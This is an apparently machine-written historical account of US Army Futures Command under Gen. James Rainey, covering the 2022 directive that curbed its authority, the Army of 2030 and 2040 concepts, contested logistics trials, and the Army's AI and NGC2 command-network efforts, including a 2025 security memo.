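# US Army Futures Command under General James Rainey, 2022–2025

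## An acting commander and narrower authority, December 2021 to October 2022

Army Futures Command (AFC) was the US Army headquarters that worked out how the Army should fight ten or twenty years ahead, and with what. From 2018 until 2025, when the Army merged it into a new command, its staff in Austin, Texas, wrote concepts for future war, designed the units that would fight it, set the requirements for new equipment and ran the Army's research laboratories. AFC was not responsible for buying the equipment. Gen. James Rainey commanded AFC for the last three of those years. When he took over, it had been without a confirmed commander for ten months and had lost its written claim to lead Army modernization five months earlier.

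Gen. Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, had pushed for the command. According to Carberry's *Marching Forward* (2022), the Army wanted one organization to handle all modernization. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on the new headquarters, Rep. Joe Wilson called it the biggest restructuring of the institutional Army since the 1970s. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy later gave the reasons in *Army Directive 2020-15 (Achieving Persistent Modernization)* (2020): scattered effort, no unity of command, no accountability, and an inability to modernize at speed or scale.

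### From requirement to purchase

A requirement is the official statement of what new equipment or software must be able to do, such as how far a missile must fly or how much fuel a vehicle may burn. Under the 2020 directive, the process starts with a short draft, the abbreviated capabilities development document, which lists the characteristics the Army would like. The Army uses that draft to request proposals from industry. Companies build prototypes, soldiers try them at events the Army calls touchpoints, and the writers revise the draft based on what the soldiers report. Once the draft is mature, it becomes a formal requirement, and the project can enter the regular acquisition system as a program of record, followed by production, fielding and years of maintenance.

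AFC did much of the early work through cross-functional teams. Each team brought together requirement writers, buyers, engineers and soldiers to work on a single problem, so that the people who would build and buy a system were present when its requirements were set. Breaking Defense's *New Army directive shakes up modernization enterprise* lists the eight teams' subjects: the network, vertical lift (helicopters and their successors), long-range fires, air and missile defense, combat vehicles, soldier lethality, synthetic training, and positioning and navigation. The teams had no power to sign contracts. AFC had to agree with the Army's civilian acquisition office on how many acquisition staff each team would get, and program executive officers under that office managed the prototype money.

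That office belongs to the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, or ASA(ALT), a Senate-confirmed civilian. Under the statutes reprinted in the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022), that official's principal duty is to supervise acquisition. The statutes also give the Secretary's civilian office, rather than the uniformed Army Staff, sole responsibility for acquisition and for research and development. The Secretary may, however, assign the Army Staff the parts of research that concern military requirements and testing.

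McCarthy's directive divided the remaining responsibilities by time frame. AFC was responsible for force design, five to 15 years out, and force development, two to seven years out. Forces Command was responsible for units that might deploy within three years. Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) trained soldiers and wrote doctrine. Its Combined Arms Center and branch schools supported AFC but remained part of TRADOC.

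The same directive also made the AFC commander the "Chief Futures Modernization Investment Officer", acting for the Secretary on all research and development, in coordination with ASA(ALT). The legal basis was a clause that lets the Secretary designate "other offices and officials". AFC and ASA(ALT) jointly set funding priorities for basic research and prototypes, and neither could shift funds away from the agreed plan without the other's consent. Disputes went to the under secretary and the vice chief of staff. According to Carberry, people in the acquisition community thought the new four-star command had too much control over funding.

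### Richardson's ten months

Gen. John "Mike" Murray, AFC's first commander, retired in December 2021. Shortly before leaving, he told Defense News that relations with the Army's acquisition office, ASA(ALT), had been rocky in places but that he was comfortable with them. Some people wanted parts of that office moved into AFC. Murray disagreed and thought the tension between two points of view was healthy.

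His deputy, Lt. Gen. James Richardson, an Army aviator who had flown the Apache attack helicopter for 30 years, became acting commander. He served until the following October, longer than anyone had expected. Anonymous current and former Army personnel attributed the delay to concern about Senate confirmation, according to a Defense News story carried by Army Times (2022). They said the Army had considered Lt. Gen. Walter Piatt for the post, but leaders feared that senators would refuse to confirm him over an allegation that he had been reluctant to send the National Guard to the Capitol during the attack of 6 January 2021. The Army nominated someone else, so it is unknown whether the Senate would have confirmed Piatt. The gap also caused problems in Austin, where Defense News' *Army Futures Command has a new commander* (2022) reported uncertainty and some turnover.

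Richardson appeared before Congress twice in May 2022 to defend the budget request for fiscal year 2023. At the first hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Army Modernization* (2022), he argued that armies win or lose by their doctrine, organization and equipment, and that "all three start with AFC". He emphasized long-range fires most, telling senators that an extended-range cannon, the Precision Strike Missile and a hypersonic missile were all on track for delivery in fiscal 2023.

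He also wanted money for M-SHORAD, a short-range air defense vehicle armed with Stinger missiles. The chief of staff had put three entries for it on his list of items the budget left out. M-SHORAD was the acting commander's best evidence that the new way of working was faster, because it had gone from idea to a platoon in Europe in three years, with four battalions planned. On the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, which would take over much of the Black Hawk helicopter's work, he defended "flying before we buy". Pilots, crew chiefs and maintainers were visiting the manufacturers and sending back corrections while AFC could still change the requirement.

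The most repeated figure that month was the 24 new systems due in soldiers' hands by 2023. Lt. Gen. Erik Peterson, the general in charge of Army programming, told the second hearing that the systems would be there "either for testing or for fielding", so a prototype on trial with one unit counted the same as a finished weapon (House Armed Services Committee, *Fiscal Year 2023 Army Modernization Programs*, 2023). The Army was also paying for the 24 by slowing upgrades to tanks and other existing vehicles. Sen. Tom Cotton calculated that its budget was 6 percent lower for research and 7 percent lower for procurement than the year before.

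### Army Directive 2022-07

By then Richardson was also answering questions about his own command's standing. On 3 May 2022, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth had signed *Army Directive 2022-07 (Army Modernization Roles and Responsibilities)*. Its stated purpose is to redefine and clarify who does what. The word "redefine" matters because Army spokespeople mostly used "clarify".

Wormuth opened by criticizing the earlier guidance for dealing with the early part of a weapon's life, when requirements are still changing, and neglecting what happens once a project becomes a program of record. She said it had also created "ambiguity regarding the primacy of acquisition authorities" that the law gives to civilians. She wrote that delivering equipment takes many organizations, "not the unitary direction of one Army command".

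The policy section rescinds Directive 2018-15, which had set out AFC's relationship with ASA(ALT), and McCarthy's Directive 2020-15, which was the basis for the investment-officer title and the joint control of research and prototype funds. It gives ASA(ALT) overall supervision of acquisition and oversight of research and development, including "associated resourcing decisions".

Then come the deletions. From Army Regulation 71-9, which governs requirements, Wormuth struck:

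- the sentence under which AFC's commander "will lead" the Army Modernization Enterprise, the Army's name for all the organizations with a hand in new equipment;
- a paragraph on AFC integrating that enterprise and aligning resources to priorities;
- the phrase "and leads modernization for the Army".

From the 2018 general order that had founded the command, she ordered the removal of:

- "AFC leads the Army's future force modernization enterprise";
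- a sentence giving AFC the job of setting strategic direction, aligning resources and holding others accountable for results;
- a sentence requiring AFC's commander to coordinate with ASA(ALT) on all research, development and acquisition.

AFC kept many of its responsibilities. It became an "enduring" command, responsible for force design and force development, and its commander remained "the capabilities developer and operational architect for the future Army". It continued to run the laboratories. The Technology Maturation Board, where AFC and ASA(ALT) had agreed on when a technology was ready to become a program, also continued, but ASA(ALT) would now write its rules.

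In the last of the deletions, Wormuth removed the AFC commander's duty to coordinate with ASA(ALT), which dated from 2018. Press accounts got this backwards. Breaking Defense, which broke the story, reported that the commander "will now coordinate" with ASA(ALT), as though the duty were new. Wormuth gave no specific reason for the deletion beyond consistency with the rest of the document. The most likely reason is that a general who "coordinates" on all acquisition matters looks like the civilian assistant secretary's equal, always entitled to be consulted. Nothing in the text stops the two offices from talking, and the background section calls for more collaboration.

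Douglas Bush, the assistant secretary who held the ASA(ALT) post, said AFC still had day-to-day control of the Army's laboratories, while his office would set policy and provide oversight. He was correcting Sen. Gary Peters, who, like Defense News, had understood that the Army's science and technology arm would move from AFC's control to ASA(ALT)'s. Civilian officials now had the final say on what to fund, though Richardson told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had gained because he now had all the Army's laboratories.

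AFC's control may have been weak even before May. McCarthy had ordered ASA(ALT) to revise the Army's acquisition regulation by January 2021 to record AFC's leading role, but the reference list in Wormuth's directive still cites the August 2018 edition. ASA(ALT), which stood to lose by the change, had apparently not published the revision sixteen months after the deadline.

### The dispute in Congress

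When Wormuth appeared before the House Armed Services Committee (2022) on 12 May, Rep. Mike Waltz asked why she was "taking authority away from warfighters" and giving it back to the bureaucracy, Inside Defense reported. Wormuth answered that this was not the intent, that the directive cleared up ambiguity about ASA(ALT)'s legal role, and that it "in no way downgrades" AFC. Tom Spoehr, a retired lieutenant general at the Heritage Foundation, told Defense News that the Army was, with a few exceptions, back to where it had been before 2018, and that AFC no longer shared in or drove acquisition.

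Under Secretary Gabe Camarillo was more direct than Wormuth, saying the main aim was to undo the earlier policies, especially 2020-15. Inside Defense reported that he suggested 2020-15 had improperly placed civilian acquisition authority below a military command.

Bush said little had changed. He told the House Armed Services Committee on 17 May that AFC "never had acquisition authority" and that the memo described how the system already worked. Rep. Mikie Sherrill, unconvinced, asked why the directive was needed if the law was clear and Bush himself had testified that unclear authority had not been a problem. Bush replied that the two older directives had made authority unclear. Sherrill then went through AFC's old functions one at a time. Bush answered "No, ma'am" when she asked whether AFC's commander still led the modernization enterprise, and "Not alone, ma'am" when she asked whether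 AFC still set strategic direction and aligned resources to priorities.

Those two answers suggest more than a clarification. Richardson, sitting beside Bush, said that day-to-day work in Austin would not change. A week earlier, he had told senators that anyone who "really read the memo" would see that AFC was the engine of Army modernization, though the word "engine" does not appear in the memo.

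Wormuth and Camarillo had the stronger legal argument. Congress had made a civilian responsible for supervising acquisition long before AFC existed, and a secretary's directive could not change that. Waltz had a stronger case about money, because AFC had held a real share of control over research and prototype funds and lost it. The statutes also did not require Wormuth to go as far as she did. They do not mention AFC, and setting strategic direction for modernization is different from buying equipment.

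According to Breaking Defense's *House lawmakers ask Army* (2022), Sherrill's amendment to the annual defense bill required the Army to send Congress a plan that named one official with primary responsibility for modernization and defined the powers of AFC and ASA(ALT). If Congress did not receive the plan within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Wormuth's directive would have "no force or effect".

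In the Senate, John Cornyn and Gary Peters proposed a stronger measure. Their text, in the Congressional Record's *Army FUTURES Act of 2022* (2022), set the same deadline for the Army's plan. If the Army missed it, AFC's commander would regain every power in Directive 2020-15 as McCarthy originally signed it. If the Army delivered the plan on time, it could have kept the 2022 arrangement in full.

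None of this became law. Carberry, writing before the defense bill was final, reported that both chambers were adding the demand for a plan. But according to the negotiators' explanatory statement, printed in the Congressional Record (2022) on 8 December, the House bill had such a provision, the Senate text had no similar one, and the final agreement left it out. President Biden signed the act on 23 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA*, and Wormuth's directive remained in effect.

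### Rainey's appointment

Camarillo announced on 7 September 2022 that the Army had nominated Rainey, then a lieutenant general. Rainey was the Army's G-3/5/7, the Pentagon staff officer responsible for operations and plans. Both the 2020 and the 2022 directives name that office as the lead integrator of modernization across the Army. He had previously run the Combined Arms Center at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, the part of TRADOC central to Army doctrine. There he had worked with Murray's staff on multi-domain operations, the Army's doctrine for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. He had also helped sketch out AFC on Pentagon whiteboards five years before his nomination.

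Rainey took command in Austin on 4 October, and Richardson retired in a ceremony immediately afterwards. Rainey called AFC "a bold idea". He told the audience, which included nearly all the Army leaders who had helped create the command, that authorities and roles mattered but that it was "way more important" who had the best ideas and could work with others.

Wormuth told Defense News the same day that she wanted him first to get the 24 systems to soldiers by the end of fiscal 2023, on the way to 35 by 2030, the target year for the reorganized force the Army called the Army of 2030. Second, she wanted him to look at least a decade past 2030 for new operational problems and the concepts and requirements that might follow from them. She also expected an assessment of the state of the command within 90 days.

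## The Army of 2030, the Army of 2040 and contested logistics, 2022 to 2024

Rainey thought the Army was largely on track with the first of the two jobs Wormuth had given him, which was to deliver new equipment by 2030. In February 2023 he told a breakfast audience at the Association of the United States Army, a private group that supports the service, that not much would change before 2030. He had moved AFC's main effort to designing the force of 2040, according to Defense News' *New Futures Command chief shifts main effort to designing Army of 2040* (2023).

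He also wanted AFC to see its job as transformation rather than modernization. By modernization he meant buying better equipment, and by transformation he meant changing the army's units, leaders, training and doctrine as well. He said an army that only modernized would end up with "a bunch of kit without the right leaders". In June 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he gave the example of the Booker, a new light combat vehicle that also needed firing ranges, motor pools and maintenance (CSIS, *Strategic Landpower Dialogue*, 2024).

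The Lexington Institute's undated commentary *Can The U.S. Army Transform Without A New Approach To Warfare?* makes a similar complaint about the list of weapons the Army wanted, which ran from hypersonic missiles to tactical lasers. It argues that a concept for defeating the enemy's way of fighting matters much more than better equipment. The Army published part of an answer in the fall of 2022, when it made multi-domain operations official doctrine, but it still had to organize units that could fight that way.

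### Why the division took over from the brigade

Rainey and Lt. Gen. Laura Potter, the Army's intelligence chief, explained the plan for the Army of 2030 in their article *Delivering the Army of 2030* (2023). For about twenty years the Army's main fighting unit had been the brigade combat team, a few thousand soldiers with their own artillery, engineers and intelligence staff. This structure suited Iraq and Afghanistan, where brigades often worked far from their parent division and the enemy had no air force.

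Cheap sensors change this. Phones, commercial drones and satellites make it hard for any large group of vehicles to hide, and an enemy who can link those sensors to long-range precise weapons can hit the vehicles even while they move. A brigade therefore has to spread out. Its commander, meanwhile, has a growing list of things to coordinate, including artillery, drones, jamming and air defense, and doing that work ties the commander to a command post that the enemy can find. Rainey and Potter concluded that brigades could not remain the main tactical unit on such a battlefield, especially without guaranteed control of the air. They wanted brigades to be smaller, with headquarters above them doing most of the coordinating:

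- The theater army, such as US Army Pacific, runs exercises and positions forces with allies in peacetime, and must be ready to lead a multinational ground force in war. It gets new units such as the multidomain task force, which combines long-range missiles with cyber, electronic and space capabilities.
- The corps fights the deep battle. It uses missiles, aircraft, drones and cyber operations to disrupt the enemy well behind the front, so that the divisions face a weaker opponent.
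- The division becomes the main tactical unit. It holds the extra artillery, air defense, engineers and intelligence, and its commander decides which brigade gets them.
- The brigade does the close fighting, with a commander who can lead from a tank turret or on foot.

The article states that division engineers would handle contested river crossings far better, but it gives no worked example. Suppose a division with three armored brigades has to cross a river while enemy drones watch both banks. Under the old arrangement, the leading brigade plans the crossing mainly with its own engineers and guns, plus whatever bridging and air defense higher headquarters lends it. The other two brigades keep their own engineers and guns. The leading brigade's staff has to time the smoke, artillery, jamming and bridge from a command post within range of the enemy's guns.

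Under the 2030 arrangement, the division commander can put most of the engineers, artillery and air defense at one site, and move them if the enemy destroys the first bridge. The division's staff sets the timing of the crossing. The brigade commander has to get the tanks across the river and away from the far bank before the enemy can target them with artillery.

However, moving guns between headquarters did not give the Army more of them. Rainey told the CSIS audience that four artillery brigades supported the 1st Infantry Division when it made the opening breach in the Iraqi defenses in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the Army of 2024 had excellent tactical equipment but a "capacity problem", meaning too few firing units as well as too few shells.

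The plan also depends heavily on communications. Rainey and Potter expected both sides to jam signals and attack satellites to stop dispersed forces from coordinating. But a brigade that has given up some of its own support needs its link to the division more than before. They offered little in their article to address this beyond a general promise of a joint command network. AFC later took up the problem through Next Generation Command and Control, its program for shared data and software.

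### Rainey's ideas about war in the 2030s

By "2040" Rainey meant the decade from 2030 to 2040. In February 2023 he had said that a force ready in 2040 has to start receiving equipment in 2035, which means building it in 2030 and planning the money even earlier. At CSIS he added that the budget process made this harder. AFC knew exactly what it wanted in 2024 and 2025, but moving money in those years was almost impossible. It could start new programs for 2030, but with some exceptions it did not yet know what it would want.

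Rainey's biggest proposed change was to reverse the roles of movement and firepower. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces mostly used artillery and air strikes to help ground troops move. Rainey had fought that way as a division commander, but he expected the Army to move troops so that it or another service could fire. Attacking had come to mean heavier losses, and land weapons could now reach ships and aircraft. A unit might therefore seize ground to give Army missiles a firing position, extend the Air Force's range or let the Navy hit a port. He pointed out that world shipping passes through only about a dozen choke points. Troops holding both shores of a strait can threaten the ships in it without very long-range weapons.

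He also thought that firing on the enemy and defending against air attack were becoming one task. MilitarySpot's *Army Faces Most Disruptive Period Since WWII* (2023) reports that he proposed a single system for both in May 2023, as a way to deter attack. A year later he explained that the weapons were the smallest part of the problem. The Army had separate radars, command systems, staff sections and commanders for the two jobs, although a unit under drone attack has to deal with both the drones and whoever launched them. He was less sure about merging the artillery and air defense branches. He suggested that crews of short-range air defense weapons have more in common with cannon crews than with soldiers who operate the long-range Patriot.

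Rainey expected much of this fighting to happen in the low airspace that ground troops and drones share. He called it the air-ground littoral, a phrase he credited to Jim Greer at Fort Leavenworth. A littoral is usually the strip where land meets sea, and Rainey expected the air-ground one to matter at least as much. He wanted ordinary infantry soldiers and tank crews to fly drones as they use their other weapons, and he thought it was too soon for a separate drone branch.

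Tom Karako, who moderated the event, asked whether all these sensors would make the battlefield transparent, and Rainey said no. He said commanders used to maneuver to avoid being seen, and if they no longer could, they would have to attack what the enemy "understands". He meant using camouflage, deception and sometimes a second-best plan, because a good opponent will predict the best one. He was optimistic because he believed a little uncertainty is enough to confuse satellites and AI. He offered no evidence for this, and if he was right, the same methods would work against the data-driven command system AFC was developing.

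American long-range weapons had a related problem, since a missile that flies hundreds of miles is of little use to a unit that cannot see that far. By June 2024 Rainey had ended the original mission of the cross-functional team for positioning and navigation and reassigned it to all-domain sensing. In its announcement the US Army said it had to see as far as it could shoot, and see again afterwards. The team was to:

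- choose and integrate sensors, and write the requirements for them;
- design the network that carries their data;
- find faster ways to process and distribute the data;
- shape the doctrine, training and organization that go with sensors, electronic warfare and navigation.

The Army expected the team to be fully operational by March 2025. Most of its staff would stay in Huntsville, Alabama, while its leaders moved to the Washington area to be near the intelligence agencies. Rainey said the Army had more trouble making sense of its data than getting enough of it.

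### The 2040 concept

Those ideas were supposed to come together in a new operating concept, which would explain how the Army would fight between 2030 and 2040. Defense Daily reported that Rainey called it probably the most important thing AFC was doing. Military Times' *The US Army moves to tweak its formations for future conflicts* (2023) reported that in March 2023 he saw a window of 18 to 24 months to work out what the future battlefield would be like, and hoped to have a draft concept by the fall. That July he promised Defense News a "1.0 version" in the fall, with a theory of victory and a list of things the Army could not yet do. Argentina's defense university reposted the interview as *Comando de futuros US Army*.

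The concept was still a draft that December, Thompson reported in *Rainey* (2023) on the Army's news site. In April 2024 more than 200 specialists met for a week at the Army Research Laboratory in Maryland to plan from the draft. It came with a list of 21 capabilities the Army would need, and the specialists wrote a roadmap for each, working backwards from 2040. Lt. Gen. David Hodne, who ran AFC's Futures and Concepts Center, acknowledged that the result would be imperfect and hasty, according to the US Army's *'Eclipse': sets foundation of a Modernization Roadmap* (2024).

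AFC wrote a 2040 concept, officially named the Army Warfighting Concept, and its planners used it, but the Army does not appear to have published a finished version. As late as March 2026, DVIDS's *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires*, an Army story about an artillery experiment, said the findings would help refine the draft. The US Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) is separate guidance from the vice chief of staff on how the Army should prepare for war. Peck (2026), in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*, gives its length as 46 pages.

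The lack of a public text matters because Rainey had said he wanted a working document for professional debate rather than a glossy brochure. Outsiders relied on his speeches, and they disagreed about how new the 2040 force should be. Maj. Roye Locklear of the Army National Guard, in *The Army of 2040* (2023), treated it as an extension of the 2030 goals and called for a yearly review of requirements. A commentary in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, argued that the Army should instead define new characteristics for the 2040 force, as its Force XXI concept had done in 1994 for the following quarter century.

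### Contested logistics and the Pacific

Contested logistics means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the ships, roads, depots and networks that the supplies depend on. Rainey was not fond of the term because he thought logistics had always been contested. But US forces had grown used to moving supplies freely, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine reminded the Army that it could not count on doing so against a major power. The 2022 doctrine included a nine-page annex on the subject.

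Contested logistics is especially hard in the Pacific, where distances are long and there are few places to land. Shane Upton, the officer leading AFC's logistics team, gave the example of a missile unit on a remote island that needs more ammunition. The Army might not be able to fly a large cargo plane there, and the enemy might already have destroyed the port. In Breaking Defense's *Army picking 2 cargo drones to pair with autonomous boats* (2024), he added that any solution had to work in Europe too, because the wars then under way were there and in the Middle East.

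Rainey announced the contested logistics team in March 2023 as an addition to AFC's original eight teams. He later said the Army had probably just realized it should have had one. He put it at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, next to Army Materiel Command, which runs the Army's supply chain and was AFC's partner on the team. According to Breaking Defense's *Army's contested logistics team close to 'fully' operational* (2023), the team would concentrate on supplying divisions and smaller units. The Army had declared the team fully operational by December 2023.

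Rainey described its work as having three parts, one of which was autonomous delivery by air, land and sea. He wanted to replace a few big vessels, each carrying a brigade's worth of equipment, with smaller, mostly uncrewed craft, so that a single hit would kill fewer people and destroy less cargo.

Another idea was to have vehicles report their own needs. Rainey compared this to a neighbor's Tesla, which sends data to its owner and its maker. In a tank or a Bradley fighting vehicle, someone still had to radio the information in or type it. Sensors would instead report fuel, ammunition, location and faults, and software would predict what the unit was about to run out of, so that convoys risking attack would carry the right supplies. In Defense News' *What is the US Army's new contested logistics team working on* (2023), Willie Nelson, a deputy to Rainey, called resupply that keeps pace with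 a unit's rate of fire a "nirvana" scenario. A more modest project, automated preventive maintenance, had already been in prototyping for years.

The last part of the effort was to reduce the supplies that units need. A hybrid Humvee burns less fuel and can run its sensors with the engine off, which also makes its heat harder for the enemy to detect. The team also looked at lighter vehicle parts, standard batteries and machines that draw water from the air.

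### From trials to requirements

Autonomous delivery got the most attention, but the trials were small. Autonomous systems resupplied squad-sized groups during the 2022 round of Project Convergence, AFC's series of large field experiments, according to the US Army's *Project Convergence 22*. The Army had also demonstrated autonomous resupply with Black Hawk helicopters, but Defense News judged in October 2023 that the capability was "not ready for prime time".

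The next big experiment, in California in early 2024, went badly for the Army's boats. The Army had accepted the prototype of a new landing craft, the Maneuver Support Vessel-Light, on 5 February, but the craft had mechanical trouble on the way and turned back. Breaking Defense's *Water games* describes Army officials watching two Marine Corps vessels instead: a leased 254-foot landing ship and a low-profile autonomous boat that carried supplies from the ship. The Marines also tried a drone that can lift 150 pounds.

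The Army asked industry for ideas for larger drones, and 24 companies responded. By October 2024 it had picked two aircraft that could carry roughly 1,000 pounds for 300 to 400 nautical miles. Upton said the Army could not buy enough drones if each cost $50 million or more. The team eventually wanted a drone that could carry much heavier loads. *Army Futures Command's Contested Logistics Cross-Functional Team* (Jones, 2025) describes a cargo drone that moves containers between ship and shore, and even an empty standard shipping container weighs several times 1,000 pounds.

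The most complete trial took place at Pearl Harbor in April 2025. Operators in Rhode Island, more than 5,000 miles away, controlled an uncrewed boat as it approached a port carrying a loaded ground robot. A local harbormaster then took over the boat and lowered its ramp, and an operator in Arizona, 3,000 miles away, drove the robot to a waiting Humvee. Jones (2025), the team's own communications lead, describes the trial in *Redefining logistics* but gives no cargo weight or failure rate. The trial showed that operators could hand over control across an ocean, but the enemy threat to the port was simulated and the ground robot had a human driver.

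None of this had become standard equipment by the end of 2024, because the Army had not yet approved the requirements. Army Futures Command's *Redstone Update* (2024) sets targets of April 2025 for approving the short draft on the boat, July 2025 for the one on the cargo drone and August 2026 for the full document on predictive logistics. In *Sustaining and Maintaining the Army's Modernization Efforts* (2024), Lt. Gen. Christopher Mohan, deputy commander of Army Materiel Command, wrote that the Army was "still behind our civilian counterparts." In December 2026 the Army was still preparing to test supply robots for the Arctic, according to Peck's *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (2026).

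At CSIS, Karako raised the more basic objection that robots might add to the burden on logistics, since they also need fuel, ammunition and protection from capture. Rainey largely agreed. He called it a myth that robots would allow a smaller military, because "somebody's got to maintain it". He said robots would move risk away from people and could make fighting units smaller, but would not shrink the Army as a whole.

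That is a reasonable defense of robots as a way to save lives, but it is hard to reconcile with the team's aim of reducing demand. If rifle platoons and tank companies shrink while the Army stays the same size, more of its people will be mechanics and technicians. In a Pacific war, the robots' spare parts and batteries would have to cross the same contested ocean.

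## AI, data, software and robots, 2023 to 2025

The plans for 2030 and 2040 both assumed that commanders would get good information quickly, and Rainey expected AI to supply much of it. He described himself as an infantry officer who had led large formations, not a data scientist. His position barely changed in three years. He wanted the Army to adopt AI as fast as it could, with people still making the decisions.

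### Rainey on AI

In August 2023 Rainey spoke at TechNet Augusta, a military communications conference in Georgia. AFCEA, which organized the conference, reported in *Gen. James Rainey* that he was "all in" on AI and compared the race for it to the nuclear arms race. He also said that no computer would ever make tactical decisions, and that trying to make decisions for commanders, rather than helping them decide, "would be a disastrous mistake".

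He was more specific at a government summit hosted by Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. According to DefenseScoop's undated article *Army Futures Command’s Gen. Rainey reflects on AI’s potential in modern warfare*, he thought AI's real military value was in letting commanders make more, better and faster decisions. He said the Army could start at once with facts about terrain and local people that commanders could know but usually do not. He reasoned that such information does not need to be as certain as the information behind a strike, where the law of armed conflict demands near certainty.

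Many errors in background information do little harm. If software misjudges the traffic on a market day, a patrol loses an hour. But an error can matter a great deal even when nobody uses the information to aim a weapon. Rainey's own example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which he said was launched on the assumption that the ground would be frozen, and it was not.

An error in the general picture can also lead to a mistaken strike. In May 1999 American bombers hit the building their planners had chosen in Belgrade, but it was the Chinese embassy, which the databases used for the strike listed at its old address. The strike killed three people. With AI, the same thing could happen faster. For example, an AI summary might wrongly state that civilians have left a village. A brigade that only wants to know which road to use might not check this carefully. Two days later, the artillery staff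 could plan a strike on the village using a map that shows it as empty.

Having a person check the output helps less than one might hope. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew least were slightly wary of it. The subjects were members of the public, so trained officers might do better. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the Pentagon's rush into AI, worries that soldiers who see people as data points on a screen could become desensitized to killing.

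In February 2024, according to NSI's summary (2024), Rainey said machines could not wholly replace soldiers, who kept an advantage in ethical judgment and curiosity. That June, at CSIS, he added instinct and the art of command, and said, "We're not going to teach computers to do that." He expected American commanders to follow the law of armed conflict even in the worst fighting. Because complying with the law takes time, he wanted American systems to be much better than the enemy's, rather than slightly faster.

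He told the CSIS audience that AI is easy to confuse. If he is right, that is another reason to doubt that a commander's picture of the battlefield can tolerate less certainty, because an enemy who wants to cause a bad strike could feed false information into it well before anyone chooses a target.

Rainey's statements about what machines cannot do date from 2023 to early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. His "never" was a prediction for which he gave little evidence. But the case for keeping a human in charge of killing does not depend on that prediction, because a machine could not answer to a court for its choices even if it chose targets better than a captain.

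At the McAleese defense conference in March 2025, Rainey talked mostly about robots and again said that "values-based" decisions should be left to soldiers. That September, a week before he retired, he told an audience in Austin that he did not know whether the Army was adopting AI as fast as it should, and that the main thing was to let people start using it.

At the same event, Rainey said the Army was finding "thousands of examples where five people can do it in a day" for jobs that had once taken 100 soldiers a week, according to DefenseScoop's *One thing Gen. Rainey says he left unaccomplished as he retires* (2025). On a seven-day week, that cuts 700 person-days of work to five. The article gives no task, unit or measurement. Rainey was probably thinking of paperwork, since he went on to joke that the Army was arguably the world's best bureaucracy. A saving that large is plausible for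 searching thousands of documents, for example, but without knowing the task, nobody can check it or find out how many mistakes the five people missed.

### The data problem and NGC2

Rainey said at Augusta that the Army could not take full advantage of AI even if all of it already worked, because the Army's data was scattered, unlabeled and not standardized. At the Scale AI summit he called the state of the data "just ridiculous". He said that if someone offered him a model that could scan an area and find all the Russian tanks, the Army could not use it.

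Much of the trouble came from having separate command systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the Army's attempt to replace them. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes four layers:

- Transport moves the data, through radios, satellite links and similar equipment.
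- Infrastructure stores and processes it, in the cloud or on computers that soldiers carry with them.
- The data layer holds the information in one shared form, where AI tools can also work on it.
- Applications are the maps and planning tools that soldiers actually use.

Suppose a drone finds an enemy rocket launcher. With separate systems, the intelligence staff pass the position to the artillery staff, who then ask the airspace staff whether a helicopter is in the way. Each group may be working from a different map. With a shared data layer, the sighting is entered once, and the artillery tool, the airspace tool and the commander's map all use that entry, even if it is wrong. Because NGC2 makes information easy to reuse, it also makes it easier for a loosely checked fact to reach the people planning a strike.

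Rainey complained at CSIS that a 50-page specification either shuts out inventions the Army has not heard of or gets it exactly what it asked for, too late to be useful. For NGC2, AFC instead published two and a half pages describing what it wanted from the network and left companies to suggest how to do it. GAO found that the Army had updated this "characteristics of need" document twice since May 2024, using lessons from tests. By 2026 the Army was also writing more detailed requirements for each layer and type of unit, which brought back much of the usual paperwork later in the process.

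The first big demonstration took place in March 2024 at Project Convergence Capstone 4, and Rainey said it proved the idea was possible. In the same experiment, a Navy cruiser passed a target track to an Army Patriot battery, and F-35 fighters passed tracks to ground forces. He thought the services still had much work to do on standard message formats.

A battalion and its higher headquarters tried NGC2 at Capstone 5 in Fort Irwin, California, in March 2025. Soldiers reported faster communications, smaller equipment and more complete data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The Army said this "validated" the approach. Favorable comments from one battalion are limited support for that claim, but they were enough for the Army to try the system on a whole division.

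### The 2025 contracts and the security memo

In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in 11 months. The team included Palantir and Microsoft. The Army used an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the normal federal purchasing rules. A second agreement went to a team led by Lockheed Martin to build a rival data layer for the 25th Infantry Division. According to the Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*, Lockheed's version would run on radios and computers the division already had.

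In his September remarks, Rainey said the 4th Infantry Division had used agentic AI, software that carries out several steps on its own, to make its fires ten times faster with a tenth of the training. Anduril, which was selling the software, described a live exercise in which soldiers used it to fire 26 howitzer missions alongside crews using the old system. It said the team on the old system struggled with delays while the other fired "digitally in seconds". Neither statement included a table of firing times.

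Three weeks before Rainey spoke, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army chief technology officer responsible for authorizing the prototype, had signed a memo calling it "very high risk". Breaking Defense first reported the memo in October. According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably get in and stay in unnoticed. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo also criticized a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

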